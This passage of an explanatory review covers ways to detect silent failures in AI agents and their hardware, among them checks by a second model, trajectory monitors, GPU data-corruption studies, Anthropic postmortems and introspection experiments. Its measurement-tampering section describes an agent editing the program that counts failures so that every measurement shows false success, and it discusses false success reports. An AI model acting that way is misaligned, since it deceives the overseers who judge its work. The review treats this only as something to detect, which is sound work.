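The second model can still catch contradictions that the first one overlooked, such as 60 litres in a 50-litre tank. Suppose 50 of 100 corrupted results contain such a contradiction and each model independently catches 80% of those. The agent alone catches 40, and the two models together catch 48. Adding more models would not expose the other 50, because they contain no contradiction. In practice the gain is probably smaller, because models with similar training are likely to overlook the same things.

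Using two models also increases false alarms. If each model flagged 26.8% of correct results, as Kraishan's agents did, and their errors were independent, at least one model would flag about 46% of correct results.

A second model works better when the text contains the evidence it needs. Kraishan's judge had to decide whether an agent had treated a result as a problem, and the agent's next message usually made this clear. The judge was less reliable at finer distinctions. Kraishan first asked it for three labels, which separated agents that acknowledged a problem from those that noticed it but explained it away. The judge's agreement with a human coder was only 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Agreement rose to 0.69 when the judge only had to answer yes or no.

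To check whether a value is correct, the second model needs information that the fault did not affect. This can be the user's original request, the service's raw response or an independent source, such as a different supplier of share prices.

Withholding the suspect value from the second model until it has its own answer also helps. Yang and colleagues found that agents often passed on a wrong number even when their own reasoning contained the right one. If the second model looks up the price without seeing the $120, simple code can compare the two numbers, and neither model has to choose between them.

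### Looking at the whole run

A run can also go wrong without any single result looking suspicious. An agent might call irrelevant tools, repeat itself or leave out part of the request. In *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories*, Pathak, Kumar and colleagues (2025) tried to detect such failures from trajectories, which are records of all the steps in a run.

They collected runs from two systems in which several LLM agents work together: a stock market assistant with three agents and nine tools, and a research and writing assistant with nine agents and six tools. To capture normal variation, they changed the user's question, the quality of the written instructions and the underlying model. For the stock assistant, 525 questions with three kinds of instructions and three models gave 4,725 runs. (The paper gives a total of 4,275, but its 1,804 normal and 2,921 anomalous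 runs also add up to 4,725.) The research assistant gave 894 runs.

Pathak and colleagues labelled a run as anomalous if it contained an error, departed from the path that an annotator expected, or used any agent or tool more than once. They reduced each run to 16 features, such as the number of steps, the tools used, the time taken and the amount of text processed. XGBoost, a method that combines many decision trees, learned from labelled examples of normal and anomalous runs. SVDD learned only from normal runs. It drew a boundary around them and flagged any run that fell outside. They tested both methods on runs held back from training. They don't list the false alarms, but the counts in the last column can be calculated from their precision, recall and accuracy.

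| System | Method | Anomalous runs caught | Normal runs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock market | XGBoost | 425 of 438 (97.0%) | 1 of 271 (0.4%) |
| Stock market | SVDD | 422 of 438 (96.3%) | 9 of 271 (3.3%) |
| Research and writing | XGBoost | 85 of 86 (98.8%) | 6 of 49 (12.2%) |
| Research and writing | SVDD | 84 of 86 (97.7%) | 12 of 49 (24.5%) |

The research assistant had higher false alarm rates, possibly because it has more agents and so more ways to complete the same request correctly. It also had only about 225 normal runs for training, compared with about 1,260 for the stock assistant. With so few examples, a detection method is likely to flag an unusual but valid sequence of steps as a failure. LLM agents produce such sequences constantly, because the same question, model and instructions can lead to different steps.

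More than 60% of the test runs were anomalous, far more than a working product should produce. If 1% of runs were anomalous and SVDD's detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, about 23% of its alarms would be correct for the stock assistant and 4% for the research assistant.

The detection rates also overstate how well the detectors catch silent corruption. Runs with an error status count as anomalies, although those failures are not silent. Repeated calls are easy to detect from features that count steps and tools. XGBoost missed 13 anomalous stock runs, which took short wrong paths with no loops or errors, and SVDD also missed all 13. A run that follows the usual steps but receives a share price of $120 instead of $100 would probably also look normal, because the most influential features describe the path rather than the values.

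Under these labels, a run counts as anomalous if the agent uses the same tool twice, even when it has a good reason to repeat the call, such as checking a price it doubts. A developer who combines re-queries with a trajectory monitor would have to label those repeats as normal before training the monitor.

### When every measurement has been altered

All these comparisons rely on at least one source that the fault did not reach. In measurement tampering, an AI system removes that source by changing the measurements people use to judge its work, so that they show success whether or not it achieved anything.

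For example, suppose a company asks an agent to repair a booking website and judges the repair by the number of failed bookings, the error log and a status page. All three take their data from one program, which the agent edits so that it no longer counts failures. The three measurements now agree, so a vote among them would confirm the repair.

*Benchmarks for Detecting Measurement Tampering* (Roger et al., 2023) provides four text datasets for testing detectors. Each example has several measurements of whether some outcome occurred. When every measurement is positive, a detector has to distinguish real successes from tampering. The measurements are identical in both cases, so the detector has to use something else, such as the activations of a model that has learned to predict the measurements. That model may represent "the outcome occurred" differently from "something altered the measurements",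 even though both lead it to predict the same positive values. Some methods beat simple baselines on most of the datasets, but none solved the problem.

Later results, such as those from a classifier that Yang and colleagues trained on activations, give this idea some support. But the wrong values in that test weren't chosen to deceive the classifier, and the models could often do the calculations themselves. If a model has no way to tell whether the website works, its activations contain no difference for a classifier to detect.

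The company can also take a measurement the agent cannot access. An employee could make a real booking and see whether it arrives, or a separate system could record every change to the counting program. If an agent has falsely reported success on 20% of a large number of tasks, checking five tasks at random has a 67% chance of exposing at least one false report, and checking ten has an 89% chance. This works only if the agent cannot tell in advance which tasks someone will check.

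## Checking the chips, software and memory an agent runs on

The agent and its monitors run on computers, which can also fail silently. A processor may multiply two numbers incorrectly, or a program may delete part of the agent's memory. The agent can then act wrongly even though every sensor and tool works. If the agent uses an LLM, these computers are often in a data centre run by another company, so the agent's developer may not be able to inspect them.

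### Faulty chips in large fleets

Silent data corruption is the computing industry's term for faulty hardware producing a wrong result without reporting an error. Most LLMs run on graphics processing units (GPUs) or similar chips, whose memory usually has error-correcting codes, extra bits that let the hardware detect and repair most accidental changes to stored data. These codes don't check arithmetic, so if a faulty circuit calculates 47 instead of 43, the memory stores 47 and the codes don't flag an error.

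Meta reported in 2025 that silent data corruption occurs at about one fault per thousand devices. Random bit flips from causes such as cosmic rays, an older problem, had fallen to about one per million. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), Meta attributed six unplanned interruptions to silent data corruption during 54 days of training its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs. Google estimated one event every week or two while training Gemini. Silent data corruption accounted for only 1.4% of unexpected GPU interruptions in the Llama 3 training, according to *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption* (2026).

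*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale* (Lei, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest published search, conducted at ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. A monitor found 18 incidents and 13 faulty GPUs in 35 million GPU-hours of training, or one incident per 1.9 million GPU-hours. At this rate, a training run on 10,000 GPUs would have an incident about every eight days on average, and an agent on eight GPUs would have one about every 28 years.

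The average is misleading for a single agent, because all the faults came from defective GPUs and recurred on the same devices. Most agents would never use a defective GPU, but an agent that keeps using one could receive many wrong results. The rate may also differ outside training. *LLM-PRISM* notes that training pushes chips to their limits, which can activate defects that the factory's tests missed.

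Many of these defects develop with use. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied 23 defective GPUs from ByteDance's data centres. Tests before deployment caught only 25% of the faults. Another 25% appeared within the first two months, a further 10% within six months, and 40% after about a year. Error codes, temperatures and clock speeds looked the same on defective and healthy GPUs, so the only way to find a fault was to check the results.

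### What faulty chips do to training

Researchers have studied silent data corruption mostly in training, which repeatedly adjusts a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. In each step, a forward pass calculates the model's predictions and their error, the loss. A backward pass then calculates the gradient, or how to change each weight to reduce the loss. If a fault changes the weights, the model keeps those changes when it later runs on healthy chips.

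Ma, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training*, obtained 15 machines that had failed a cloud company's tests. They paired each with a healthy machine and trained identical models on both. Healthy machines gave exactly the same results, so any difference within a pair revealed a hardware error. To measure errors in single calculations, they replaced each wrong result with the correct one before the next calculation.

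On the worst machine, 2.9% of the values from one type of calculation were wrong, while three others made no errors in this test. Some wrong values were off by a factor of more than 100. Even so, the error in the gradient never exceeded 5.1% of the gradient's size.

When the researchers stopped correcting the errors, the weights on the faulty machines drifted away from those on the healthy ones, but the loss curves looked identical. Ma and colleagues also trained an existing model further on six question-answering tasks, and most faulty machines produced about the same accuracy as a healthy one. The models' answers usually differed no more than if the researchers had shuffled the training data differently. But on one machine, the loss jumped near the end of training on one task, and the final model scored 0% instead of 91%.

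Researchers can study real errors on faulty machines, but they can't choose where those errors occur. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) introduced errors by flipping single bits in the inputs to matrix multiplications on one GPU. Only flips in the exponent, the part of a stored number that sets its scale, had a measurable effect. Errors in the forward pass mostly caused brief disturbances, while errors in the backward pass did more damage because they directly affected the weight updates.

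The loss also depended on how often errors occurred. After 1,000 steps, a small model trained without errors had a loss of 4.30. The loss was the same with errors in one step out of a thousand, but rose to 4.33 with errors in one step out of a hundred, 4.77 with one in ten and 7.38 with errors in every step.

In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared the parts of a model more closely by corrupting the output of one part at a time and tracking the loss. An LLM uses a mechanism called attention to combine information from different words. It calculates queries and keys, which determine how much each word draws on the others, and values, which carry the information itself.

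| Where the fault occurred | Immediate effect on the loss | Effect at the end of the run |
|---|---|---|
| Queries and keys, forward pass | Small | Largest of the forward faults |
| Values and feed-forward layers, forward pass | Large | Mostly faded |
| Gradients, backward pass | Similar for most parts | Large for most parts |

Faults in queries and keys are hard to detect because the next operation converts the scores computed from them into shares that add up to 1, so the result has a normal size even if the model is drawing on the wrong words.

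Altenbernd and colleagues found little lasting harm from forward faults, but they flipped only one bit at a time, while Xia and colleagues flipped four bits in each of 100,000 values. Both studies introduced errors far more often than real chips are known to. Xia and colleagues' runs lasted only about 800 to 950 steps after the first possible fault, so the damage might fade over a full training run. *Connecting the Impact of Silent Data Corruption With Different Training Characteristics*, which used real faulty hardware, found that the harm depends strongly on how stable the training is.

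### Known-answer tests

A known-answer test gives the system an input whose correct output is known and checks whether the system produces that output. The cloud company that supplied Ma and colleagues' machines does this with a short LLM training run, comparing the results with stored correct ones. Meta's Fleetscanner tests machines during maintenance and covers the whole fleet every 45 to 60 days. Meta's Ripple runs tests lasting milliseconds to seconds alongside normal work and covers the fleet in days.

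The interval between tests sets the detection delay. If a fault starts at a random time between tests 60 days apart, it goes undetected for 30 days on average, even if the next test always catches it.

A test may well miss a hardware defect, because many defects cause errors only occasionally or only for certain inputs. Lei and colleagues trained a small model 50 times on a defective GPU with identical settings, and only one run went wrong. When Zheng and colleagues repeated the work that had exposed each GPU's fault, the share of wrong results ranged from one in 100 million to 100%. If a fault spoils one test run in a thousand, a developer needs about 3,000 runs for a 95% chance of seeing it.

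Zheng and colleagues say that synthetic stress tests miss more than 60% of defective GPUs. Lei and colleagues estimate that hardware diagnostic suites catch about 70%, and that finding one faulty GPU this way takes more than eight hours. The estimates differ widely, perhaps because they refer to different tests, but by either estimate the tests leave many faulty chips in use.

### Repeating the work

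Another method is to run the same calculation twice and compare the results bit by bit. This tests the chip on the agent's real inputs, which may differ from the inputs used in a known-answer test. The second run should use a different chip, since a circuit that always makes the same error will give the same wrong answer twice.

Software must also produce identical results every time on healthy hardware. Otherwise, harmless differences, such as those from adding numbers in a different order, look like faults. Zheng and colleagues found that enforcing identical results changed the duration of a training step by less than 0.01%.

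Repeating everything doubles the computation, so engineers look for ways to repeat less. LLM training already calculates some results twice, because storing them between the forward and backward passes would take too much memory. Lei and colleagues' monitor keeps a short fingerprint of the first result and compares it with the second. Both calculations use the same GPU, but the comparison can still catch a fault because none of the faults the researchers observed produced an error every time.

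The slowdown from checking also depends on how often the software compares results. Zheng and colleagues compared results after every small GPU program, which increased running time by 684%. Comparing them only where GPUs exchange data added 4.3%, but this identified only the faulty GPU, not the calculation that had failed. On two defective GPUs, detailed measurement made errors rarer, probably because it changed the timing of the work.

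### Watching training statistics

Developers already record the loss during training, so monitoring it takes almost no extra work. But errors are often hard to see in the loss. When Zheng and colleagues changed 10% of the values in a model's calculations by 1% or 10%, the loss initially differed by less than 5%, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

Altenbernd and colleagues instead monitor the size of each weight update. If it suddenly jumps, especially together with the gradient, their monitor repeats the training step. In tests on models with 60 million to 1.3 billion weights, planted errors raised the final loss by 0.08 to 0.12. With the monitor, the final loss returned to normal. The monitor added about 1% to the running time and raised no false alarms in runs without errors.

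Xia and colleagues got worse results from the same approach. It added 11 to 12% to the running time and, when each fault corrupted only ten values, removed about 40% of the lasting increase in loss. Their own system recalculates queries and keys, monitors the size of other results and rescales gradients so that bit flips do less harm. It removed nearly all of the increase, and added 1.65% to one model's running time and 6.76% to another's.

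The two teams planted different faults, and each reported that its own method worked better. Both assumed that the error would not recur when the software repeated the step, but a permanently defective chip may produce it again.

An agent's weights don't change in everyday use, so there are no weight updates to monitor. Known-answer tests, repeated calculations and checksums still work.

### Checksums on matrix products

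LLMs spend much of their computing time multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. A checksum can test a product without repeating the whole multiplication. Take

$$A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}, \quad B = \begin{pmatrix} 5 & 6 \\ 7 & 8 \end{pmatrix}, \quad AB = \begin{pmatrix} 19 & 22 \\ 43 & 50 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The rows of $AB$ add up to 41 and 93. The software can calculate these totals without using $AB$. It adds up the rows of $B$ to get 11 and 15, then multiplies $A$ by that column:

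$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 3 & 4 \end{pmatrix}\begin{pmatrix} 11 \\ 15 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 41 \\ 93 \end{pmatrix}.$$

In the same way, the columns of $A$ add up to 4 and 6, and multiplying the row $(4, 6)$ by $B$ gives the column totals of $AB$, 62 and 72.

Suppose a flipped bit turns the 43 into 47. The second row adds up to 97 instead of 93, and the first column to 66 instead of 62. The error must be where that row and column meet, and subtracting 4 corrects it. If a second error lowered the 50 to 46, the row total would be right again, but both column totals would be wrong. If errors of +4 and −4 alternated around all four entries, every total would be right and the checks would miss them.

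The saving grows with the size of the matrices. Multiplying two matrices with 4,096 rows and columns takes about 69 billion multiplications, while predicting the row totals takes about 17 million, plus some additions.

Rounding makes checksums harder to use. Many LLMs use a number format called bfloat16, which stores numbers between 32 and 64 only in steps of 0.25. In a row of 4,096 such numbers, the rounding errors typically add up to about 4.6, so an error of 4 would not stand out. When Ma and colleagues tried checksums with bfloat16, they got false alarms on healthy machines. With a more precise format, the checksums flagged errors frequently on only one of the faulty machines and rarely or never on the others. The researchers suggest the missed errors may have been too small or occurred outside matrix multiplication.

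Lei and colleagues avoid the rounding problem by calculating the checksum before the result is rounded. This works because many GPUs add up products in a more precise format and round only the final result. Their monitor also checks attention by testing whether certain totals in the backward pass match, as they should. If a checksum looks suspicious, the monitor repeats that part of the calculation while the GPU would otherwise be idle, and reports a fault only if the results differ.

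The complete monitor, including the fingerprints, slowed training by 0.86%. Other methods later found only one more incident in the training runs it covered. Those methods might miss the same faults as the monitor, so the number of missed incidents could be higher.

Checksums are designed to catch accidental corruption, but someone can also tamper with a model's weights deliberately. Scripps News describes a demonstration in which the security firm Eclypsium did this remotely. A developer can detect such tampering by comparing a cryptographic hash (a fingerprint that is very hard to forge) of the weights in memory with one recorded at release.

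### Three faults at once in Claude

The software that runs a model can corrupt its output even if every chip works. Anthropic's 2025 postmortem covers three such faults, which overlapped that August and September.

From 5 August, the first bug sent about 0.8% of Claude Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers, which were set up for much longer texts. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic distributed traffic made this more common, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. A user whose request went to a wrong server was likely to get the same server again. About 30% of people who used the coding agent Claude Code in this period had at least one message go to the wrong type of server.

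The second fault, a wrong setting introduced on 25 August, gave a high probability to some words that should have been very unlikely. Thai or Chinese characters appeared in answers to English questions, and some code contained obvious syntax errors.

The third fault was in a compiler, a program that translates code into instructions for a chip. Claude writes by calculating a probability for each possible next token (a word or part of a word) and choosing among the likely ones. In 2024, Anthropic found that the most likely token was sometimes dropped from the selection, because parts of the calculation used different precision and ranked different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround, then removed it in August 2025 when they fixed the precision problem. The workaround had also been hiding a separate compiler bug. Without it, a fast method for finding the most likely tokens sometimes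 returned completely wrong results. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether debugging tools were on.

Anthropic's usual checks include benchmarks, safety evaluations, manual spot checks and a trial release to a small group. They did not reveal the problem, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes and partly because the evaluations were noisy. Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic could not distinguish their complaints from the usual variation in feedback until late that month. Privacy rules also limited which conversations engineers could read.

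Anthropic corrected the routing, removed the incorrect setting and replaced the fast word-selection method with an exact one. It also added a test for unexpected characters, developed evaluations that better distinguish working versions from broken ones, and said it would run evaluations continuously on the systems that serve users.

### An agent that lost its earlier reasoning

Anthropic's April 2026 report describes a fault in an agent's memory. Claude Code normally keeps its earlier reasoning in the conversation history as a record of why it made each edit. On 26 March, to save money, Anthropic released a change that was supposed to delete old reasoning once when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. Instead, it deleted all but the latest block of reasoning on every turn for the rest of the session.

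The shortened history was still in a valid format, so the agent kept working. Users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. Their usage limits also seemed to run out faster, probably because the changing history prevented the system from reusing stored work.

The change had passed human and automated code reviews, several kinds of automated tests and use by Anthropic's own staff. The fault appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Engineers took more than a week to find the cause. Afterwards, they had Claude review the faulty code. Opus 4.7 found the bug when it had all the relevant code, but the older Opus 4.6 did not.

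The same report describes two other changes that made Claude Code worse. On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default amount of reasoning to reduce delays. Anthropic told users about this change, so it was not a silent fault. On 16 April, it added an instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100. Weeks of internal tests had shown no loss of quality. After complaints, Anthropic ran broader evaluations, and one showed a 3% drop.

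| Fault | Introduced | Main fix | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests to wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | 4 September | 30 |
| Unlikely words | 25 August 2025 | 2 September | 8 |
| Deleted reasoning | 26 March 2026 | 10 April | 15 |
| Word limits | 16 April 2026 | 20 April | 4 |

Anthropic said users' reports allowed it to find and fix the problems. It said more of its staff would use the same version as the public, and that it would run a broad set of evaluations for every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It would also test changes that might reduce quality for longer and release them gradually.

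Checking the stored history directly could have caught the deleted reasoning sooner. Software can count the reasoning blocks before and after each turn and raise an alarm if the number falls when it shouldn't. This is simpler than asking the model whether its memory has changed. A known-answer test could also record a fact in the agent's early reasoning, leave the session idle for over an hour, and check several turns later whether the fact is still in the history.

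### Why average scores miss these faults

A benchmark score is an average over many tasks, so it changes little when a fault affects few requests. Suppose a developer tests a healthy version and a faulty version on separate sets of items. The number of items needed in each arm of the comparison is about

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2},$$

where $p_1$ and $p_2$ are the true success rates of the two versions. The 1.96 limits the false alarm rate to 5%, counting changes in either direction. The 0.84 gives a power of 80%, which means that the test detects a real difference of this size four times out of five.

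For a healthy success rate of 80%, the formula gives these numbers.

| Effect of the fault | New success rate | Items per arm |
|---|---|---|
| 16% of requests fail completely | 67.2% | 180 |
| The score drops by 3 points | 77% | 2,900 |
| 0.8% of requests fail completely | 79.36% | 62,000 |

The number of items required grows with the inverse square of the drop, so a test large enough to detect Anthropic's routing fault in its worst hour could have missed it for weeks beforehand. Even 62,000 is optimistic, because misrouted requests got worse answers but did not all fail. If the fault had halved the success rate on those requests, the developer would need about 250,000 items per arm.

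Adding items to a benchmark doesn't help if none of them trigger the fault. A benchmark that runs each task without a break never leaves a session idle for an hour, so it would not have revealed the deleted reasoning.

### Tests that need fewer items

One improvement is a paired test, which runs both versions on the same items and counts only the items whose result changes. This removes the variation caused by some items being harder than others. If a healthy version always gives the same answer to the same input, a fault that makes 0.8% of requests fail turns about 0.64% of items from right to wrong and none from wrong to right. By chance, six changes would all go in the same direction only 3% of the time. A paired test needs about 1,240 items to have an 80% chance of finding at least six changes, which is about a fiftieth as many as the unpaired test needs.

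LLMs usually choose their words partly at random, which weakens this advantage. If chance alone turns 5% of items from right to wrong and another 5% from wrong to right, the paired test needs about 20,000 items to detect the same fault. Holding the random choices fixed in both versions reduces that number again.

The developer can also score each group of servers separately. Suppose a company has 125 equal groups, and a fault cuts the success rate on one of them from 80% to 40%. That group handles 0.8% of requests, so the overall score falls by only 0.32 points. In a test of that group alone, the score falls by 40 points, and about 20 items per arm are enough to detect the drop. Testing 125 groups gives 125 chances of a false alarm, so the developer needs a stricter threshold and about 50 items per group. That is 6,250 items in total, instead of 250,000. The developer can split results the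 same way by chip type, software version or how long a session has been idle.

A third method compares the system with a reference implementation, a slower or simpler version that the developer trusts. Both versions receive the same text, and the test compares their probabilities for each next word instead of their final answers. A 500-word reply provides 500 comparisons, and the test can detect an error even if the model later recovers from it. If a bug drops the most likely word once in 10,000 choices, comparing 30,000 choices, or 60 such replies, gives a 95% chance of catching it.

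Small differences between the versions are normal because chips round numbers differently, so the comparison needs a tolerance. The test also has to run under the same conditions as the real service. Anthropic's compiler bug appeared only with certain model configurations and numbers of simultaneous requests, and the same code gave correct results on ordinary processors. A reference implementation can't reveal an error in the text that both versions receive. For example, if the software has already deleted the agent's earlier reasoning, both will produce matching output from the same incomplete text.

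## Asking a model whether its own state was altered

Asking a model whether something has altered its state would be simpler than using checksums, known-answer tests or reference implementations, which all examine the model from outside. But an LLM can answer fluently without examining its state, because its training text includes many people's descriptions of their own thoughts. Researchers test whether the answer depends on the state by making a known change inside the model, keeping its text input the same, and comparing its answers with and without the change.

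### Planting a concept in the activations

An LLM represents each token as a long list of numbers, called activations. Dozens of layers each add their results to this list, and the model uses the final list to choose the next token. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in this space of numbers, so a researcher can calculate a vector for a concept and add it to the activations.

For example, suppose a toy model has only three numbers per token. Just before it answers the request "Tell me about bread", its activations are (2, 5, 1). Averaged over the same request with many other words, they are (1, 3, 1). The difference, (1, 2, 0), is a vector for bread. To inject bread at strength 2, the researcher adds (2, 4, 0) to the activations while the model reads about something else. In general,

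$$h' = h + \alpha v,$$

where $h$ is the list of activations at one layer, $v$ is the concept vector and $\alpha$ is the strength. The model then tends to bring up bread, although the word appears nowhere in its input. This is silent corruption of an internal channel.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) tested whether Anthropic's Claude models could detect changes to their own internal state. Lindsey told the model that a researcher could inject thoughts into its network, then asked whether it detected one and what it was about. A trial counted as a success only if the model gave a coherent answer, named the right concept, and said yes before using the word for it. The last condition matters because a model that has already written "bread" for no reason could infer the injection from its own text. The work first appeared in October 2025 with a summary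 page, *Signs of introspection in large language models* (Anthropic, 2025).

Claude Opus 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials when the injection was made about two thirds of the way through its layers at the most effective strength. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the Claude models that Anthropic had released to the public claimed to detect one, which is still compatible with a false alarm rate of up to about 3%. The 20% may understate how well the model would work as an alarm, since an alarm only has to detect the injection, not name the concept.

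The model usually missed weak injections, while strong ones dominated its answer. With a strong injection of "dust", it claimed to see a speck of dust. In another trial, where the injected concept was "ocean", it denied detecting anything and then mentioned that the ocean remained calm.

Other results are less encouraging for an alarm. The model detected random vectors only when they were much larger, and even then it detected only 9 in 100. The errors of a faulty chip are probably more like a random vector than like the concept of bread. The model also did much worse when Lindsey didn't explain the experiment and asked only whether it was experiencing anything unusual. It answered yes in 20% of runs without an injection and 42% of runs with one, but only 2 of 50 answers seemed to refer to the injected concept.

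Lindsey also tested whether a model can recognize words in its reply that it did not choose. When Lindsey inserted a random word into the reply and asked whether the model had meant to say it, the model usually called the word an accident. It did so less often when Lindsey had also injected the matching concept into its activations before the reply, and it sometimes invented a reason for choosing the word. The model evidently uses its earlier activations to judge what it intended, so someone who can alter both the reply and those activations can get past the check.

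### How a change becomes a "yes"

Macar and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, traced detection inside Gemma 3 27B, a model with published weights. They found two stages:

1. Soon after the injection, many small components respond to it. Each is sensitive to a few directions, and there are hundreds of thousands of them. The researchers call these evidence carriers.
2. In later layers, other components, called gates, normally push the model towards answering no. The evidence carriers turn the gates down, which leaves the model free to say yes.

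The researchers confirmed this by changing the components directly. When they reset the gates to their normal activity during an injection, the detection rate fell from 39.5% to 10.1%. When they copied the turned-down gate activity into runs without an injection, the model falsely claimed to detect one in up to 25.1% of them.

The default "no" comes from the later stages of training. Before those stages, Gemma reported an injection in about 40% of trials, whether or not there was one. In a second model, OLMo 3.1 32B, the false alarms disappeared only after training on pairs of better and worse answers, not after training to imitate good answers.

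The same training also seems to make models too reluctant to say yes. When Macar and colleagues removed the direction in Gemma's activations that makes it refuse requests, detection at one strength rose from 10.8% to 63.8%, and false alarms rose from 0% to 7.3%. In a separate experiment, adding one trained vector to the model raised detection by about 75 percentage points on concepts not used to train the vector, with no false alarms.

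Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic study of language model introspection*, found that components had similarly separate roles in three smaller models. They injected a concept at one of ten marked words and asked the model to identify the word or answer "none". One group of components influenced whether the model reported a change, and one or two components in a later layer helped select the position. Resetting the first group suppressed reports even when the later components still carried information about the position.

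This test doesn't need another LLM to judge the answers, but its false alarm rates were much higher. The models picked the right word in 44 to 66% of trials on average, where guessing would give 10%. But they also named a word in 11 to 37% of trials with no injection. When the labels were digits in shuffled order, Llama 3.1 8B did so in 87% of those trials. The detection figures are also favourable, because Zou and colleagues used the concepts that each model had located best in earlier trials.

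### Signals that do not reach the answer

A model can answer no even when its internal state contains a clear sign that it was altered. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, injected a concept vector into a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model while it processed the first exchange of a conversation. They removed the vector before asking about the injection, so the model could detect it only from what it had stored about the earlier text. The injection raised the probability of a "yes" from 0.2% to 0.3%.

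The researchers then used the logit lens, which converts the activations at an intermediate layer into word probabilities as if that layer were the last. Around layers 58 to 62 of 64, the probability of "yes" approached 100% when there had been an injection. The final two or three layers then strongly reduced it.

*Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (Lederman and Mahowald, 2026) reports the same pattern in two much larger models. When the models denied an injection, the ratio of "yes" to "no" in the middle layers was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than in clean runs. A developer with access to the weights could therefore read the signal from those layers instead of relying on the model's answer.

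The wording of the question strongly affects the answer. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues added a document that explained how a model could access its earlier states and cited Lindsey's results. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, compared with 0.8% in clean runs. But when the question asked vaguely whether some concept seemed salient, meaningless filler text of the same length worked better than the explanation. On Llama 3.3 70B, the explanatory document cut accuracy from 75.2% to 37.9%, below the 50% expected from guessing. A developer would have to test the exact question on the exact model and retest it after every update.

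### Sensing a change without knowing what changed

Lederman and Mahowald repeated Lindsey's experiment with 821 concepts on Qwen3 235B and Llama 3.1 405B. Depending on the layer, Qwen detected 3.6 to 53.9% of injections but never named more than 13.9% of the concepts correctly. Llama detected up to 31.7% and named up to 12.9%. Neither model raised a false alarm, but Qwen had only 30 clean trials and Llama only 50.

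The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concept. Of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The researchers conclude that the models detect something unusual, then guess a common, concrete word. In another test, they put the concept word into the model's earlier reply as a hint. This improved naming more than detection, which suggests the two rely on different mechanisms.

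Pearson-Vogel and colleagues found evidence that some information about an injected concept survives. When their model chose from a list of nine concepts, its late layers identified "programming" almost every time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". Lederman and Mahowald object that injecting a concept makes the word for it more likely, so the model might pick it from the list without recognising the injection.

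In either case, such a model is better at detecting a fault than at isolating it. Its "yes" may be a reason to investigate, but its account of what happened could send an engineer looking for the wrong fault.

### Does this count as self-knowledge?

A person can tell that she is hungry without observing her own behaviour, while other people have to infer it from her expression, her words or a measurement. Philosophers call this privileged access. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) uses the hunger example to explain the dispute over whether an LLM's reports about itself depend on states that outsiders cannot see or on inference from public evidence. It describes an earlier experiment in which models reported their temperature, a setting that controls how random their word choice is. The reports followed the style of the text, so a model that had just written a "factual" sentence generally reported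 a low temperature, whatever the real setting.

In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue that the injection experiments don't establish introspection either. They found that models could not reliably distinguish a change to their internal state from a manipulation of their input. A model that says its state was altered may therefore be reacting to anything unusual, rather than to a change in its state specifically.

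Zou and colleagues accept that the mechanism may be anomaly detection but do not see this as an objection. They count detecting an internal change as introspection if the model's report depends on the change, the model arrives at the report internally, and the report does more than put the injected concept into words. Lindsey sets a similar standard but also requires the model to represent that it has a certain thought before reporting it. Lindsey has only indirect evidence that models do this.

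A more basic objection is that an injection might make a model say yes to everything. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) presents this as a real problem in small models, after testing Llama 3.1 8B on questions such as whether the Moon is made of green cheese. Lindsey found no such effect in Opus 4.1. The larger models that Lederman and Mahowald tested showed little bias toward yes on plain factual questions, but showed more on questions closer to the experiment. At one setting, Qwen claimed in 29% of trials to feel that it had hands, and in 16% it agreed that someone was injecting thoughts into a cow. It still reported injections in itself more often than it made either of these claims.

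A monitor can use an anomaly detector whether or not it counts as self-knowledge. But if Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel are right, unusual input will also set it off, so an agent that reads a strange web page might report a fault in itself. Not every oddity has this effect, since Lederman and Mahowald's unexplained hint words caused no false alarms in runs without an injection. A developer would need to measure false alarms on the strange but legitimate text the agent encounters in its work.

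### Training a model to notice

In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained seven models to report injections. The training set covered 500 concepts and included clean runs, random vectors and prompts that suggested the wrong concept. They then tested the models on 121 concepts outside the training set. The best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of injections and named 71.2% of the concepts. None of the seven raised a false alarm on clean inputs in this test, but Gemma 2 9B had false alarm rates of 4 to 6% when the researchers varied which token received the injection.

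Training made the models good at detecting one family of changes. Rivera and Africa calculated concept vectors in ten other ways and compared their directions with those used in training. Gemma 2 9B detected 64 to 96% of the vectors that pointed in a similar direction, but at most 9% of those that pointed elsewhere and none of the random ones. Training had taught it to report no injection for random vectors, which suits a test for tampering but not a search for hardware faults.

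Rivera and Africa also tested whether a model that can notice a change is better at resisting it. They asked 150 factual questions while injecting a vector for a particular wrong answer and counted how often the model gave that answer.

| Model | Injections detected, before and after training | Targeted wrong answers, before and after training |
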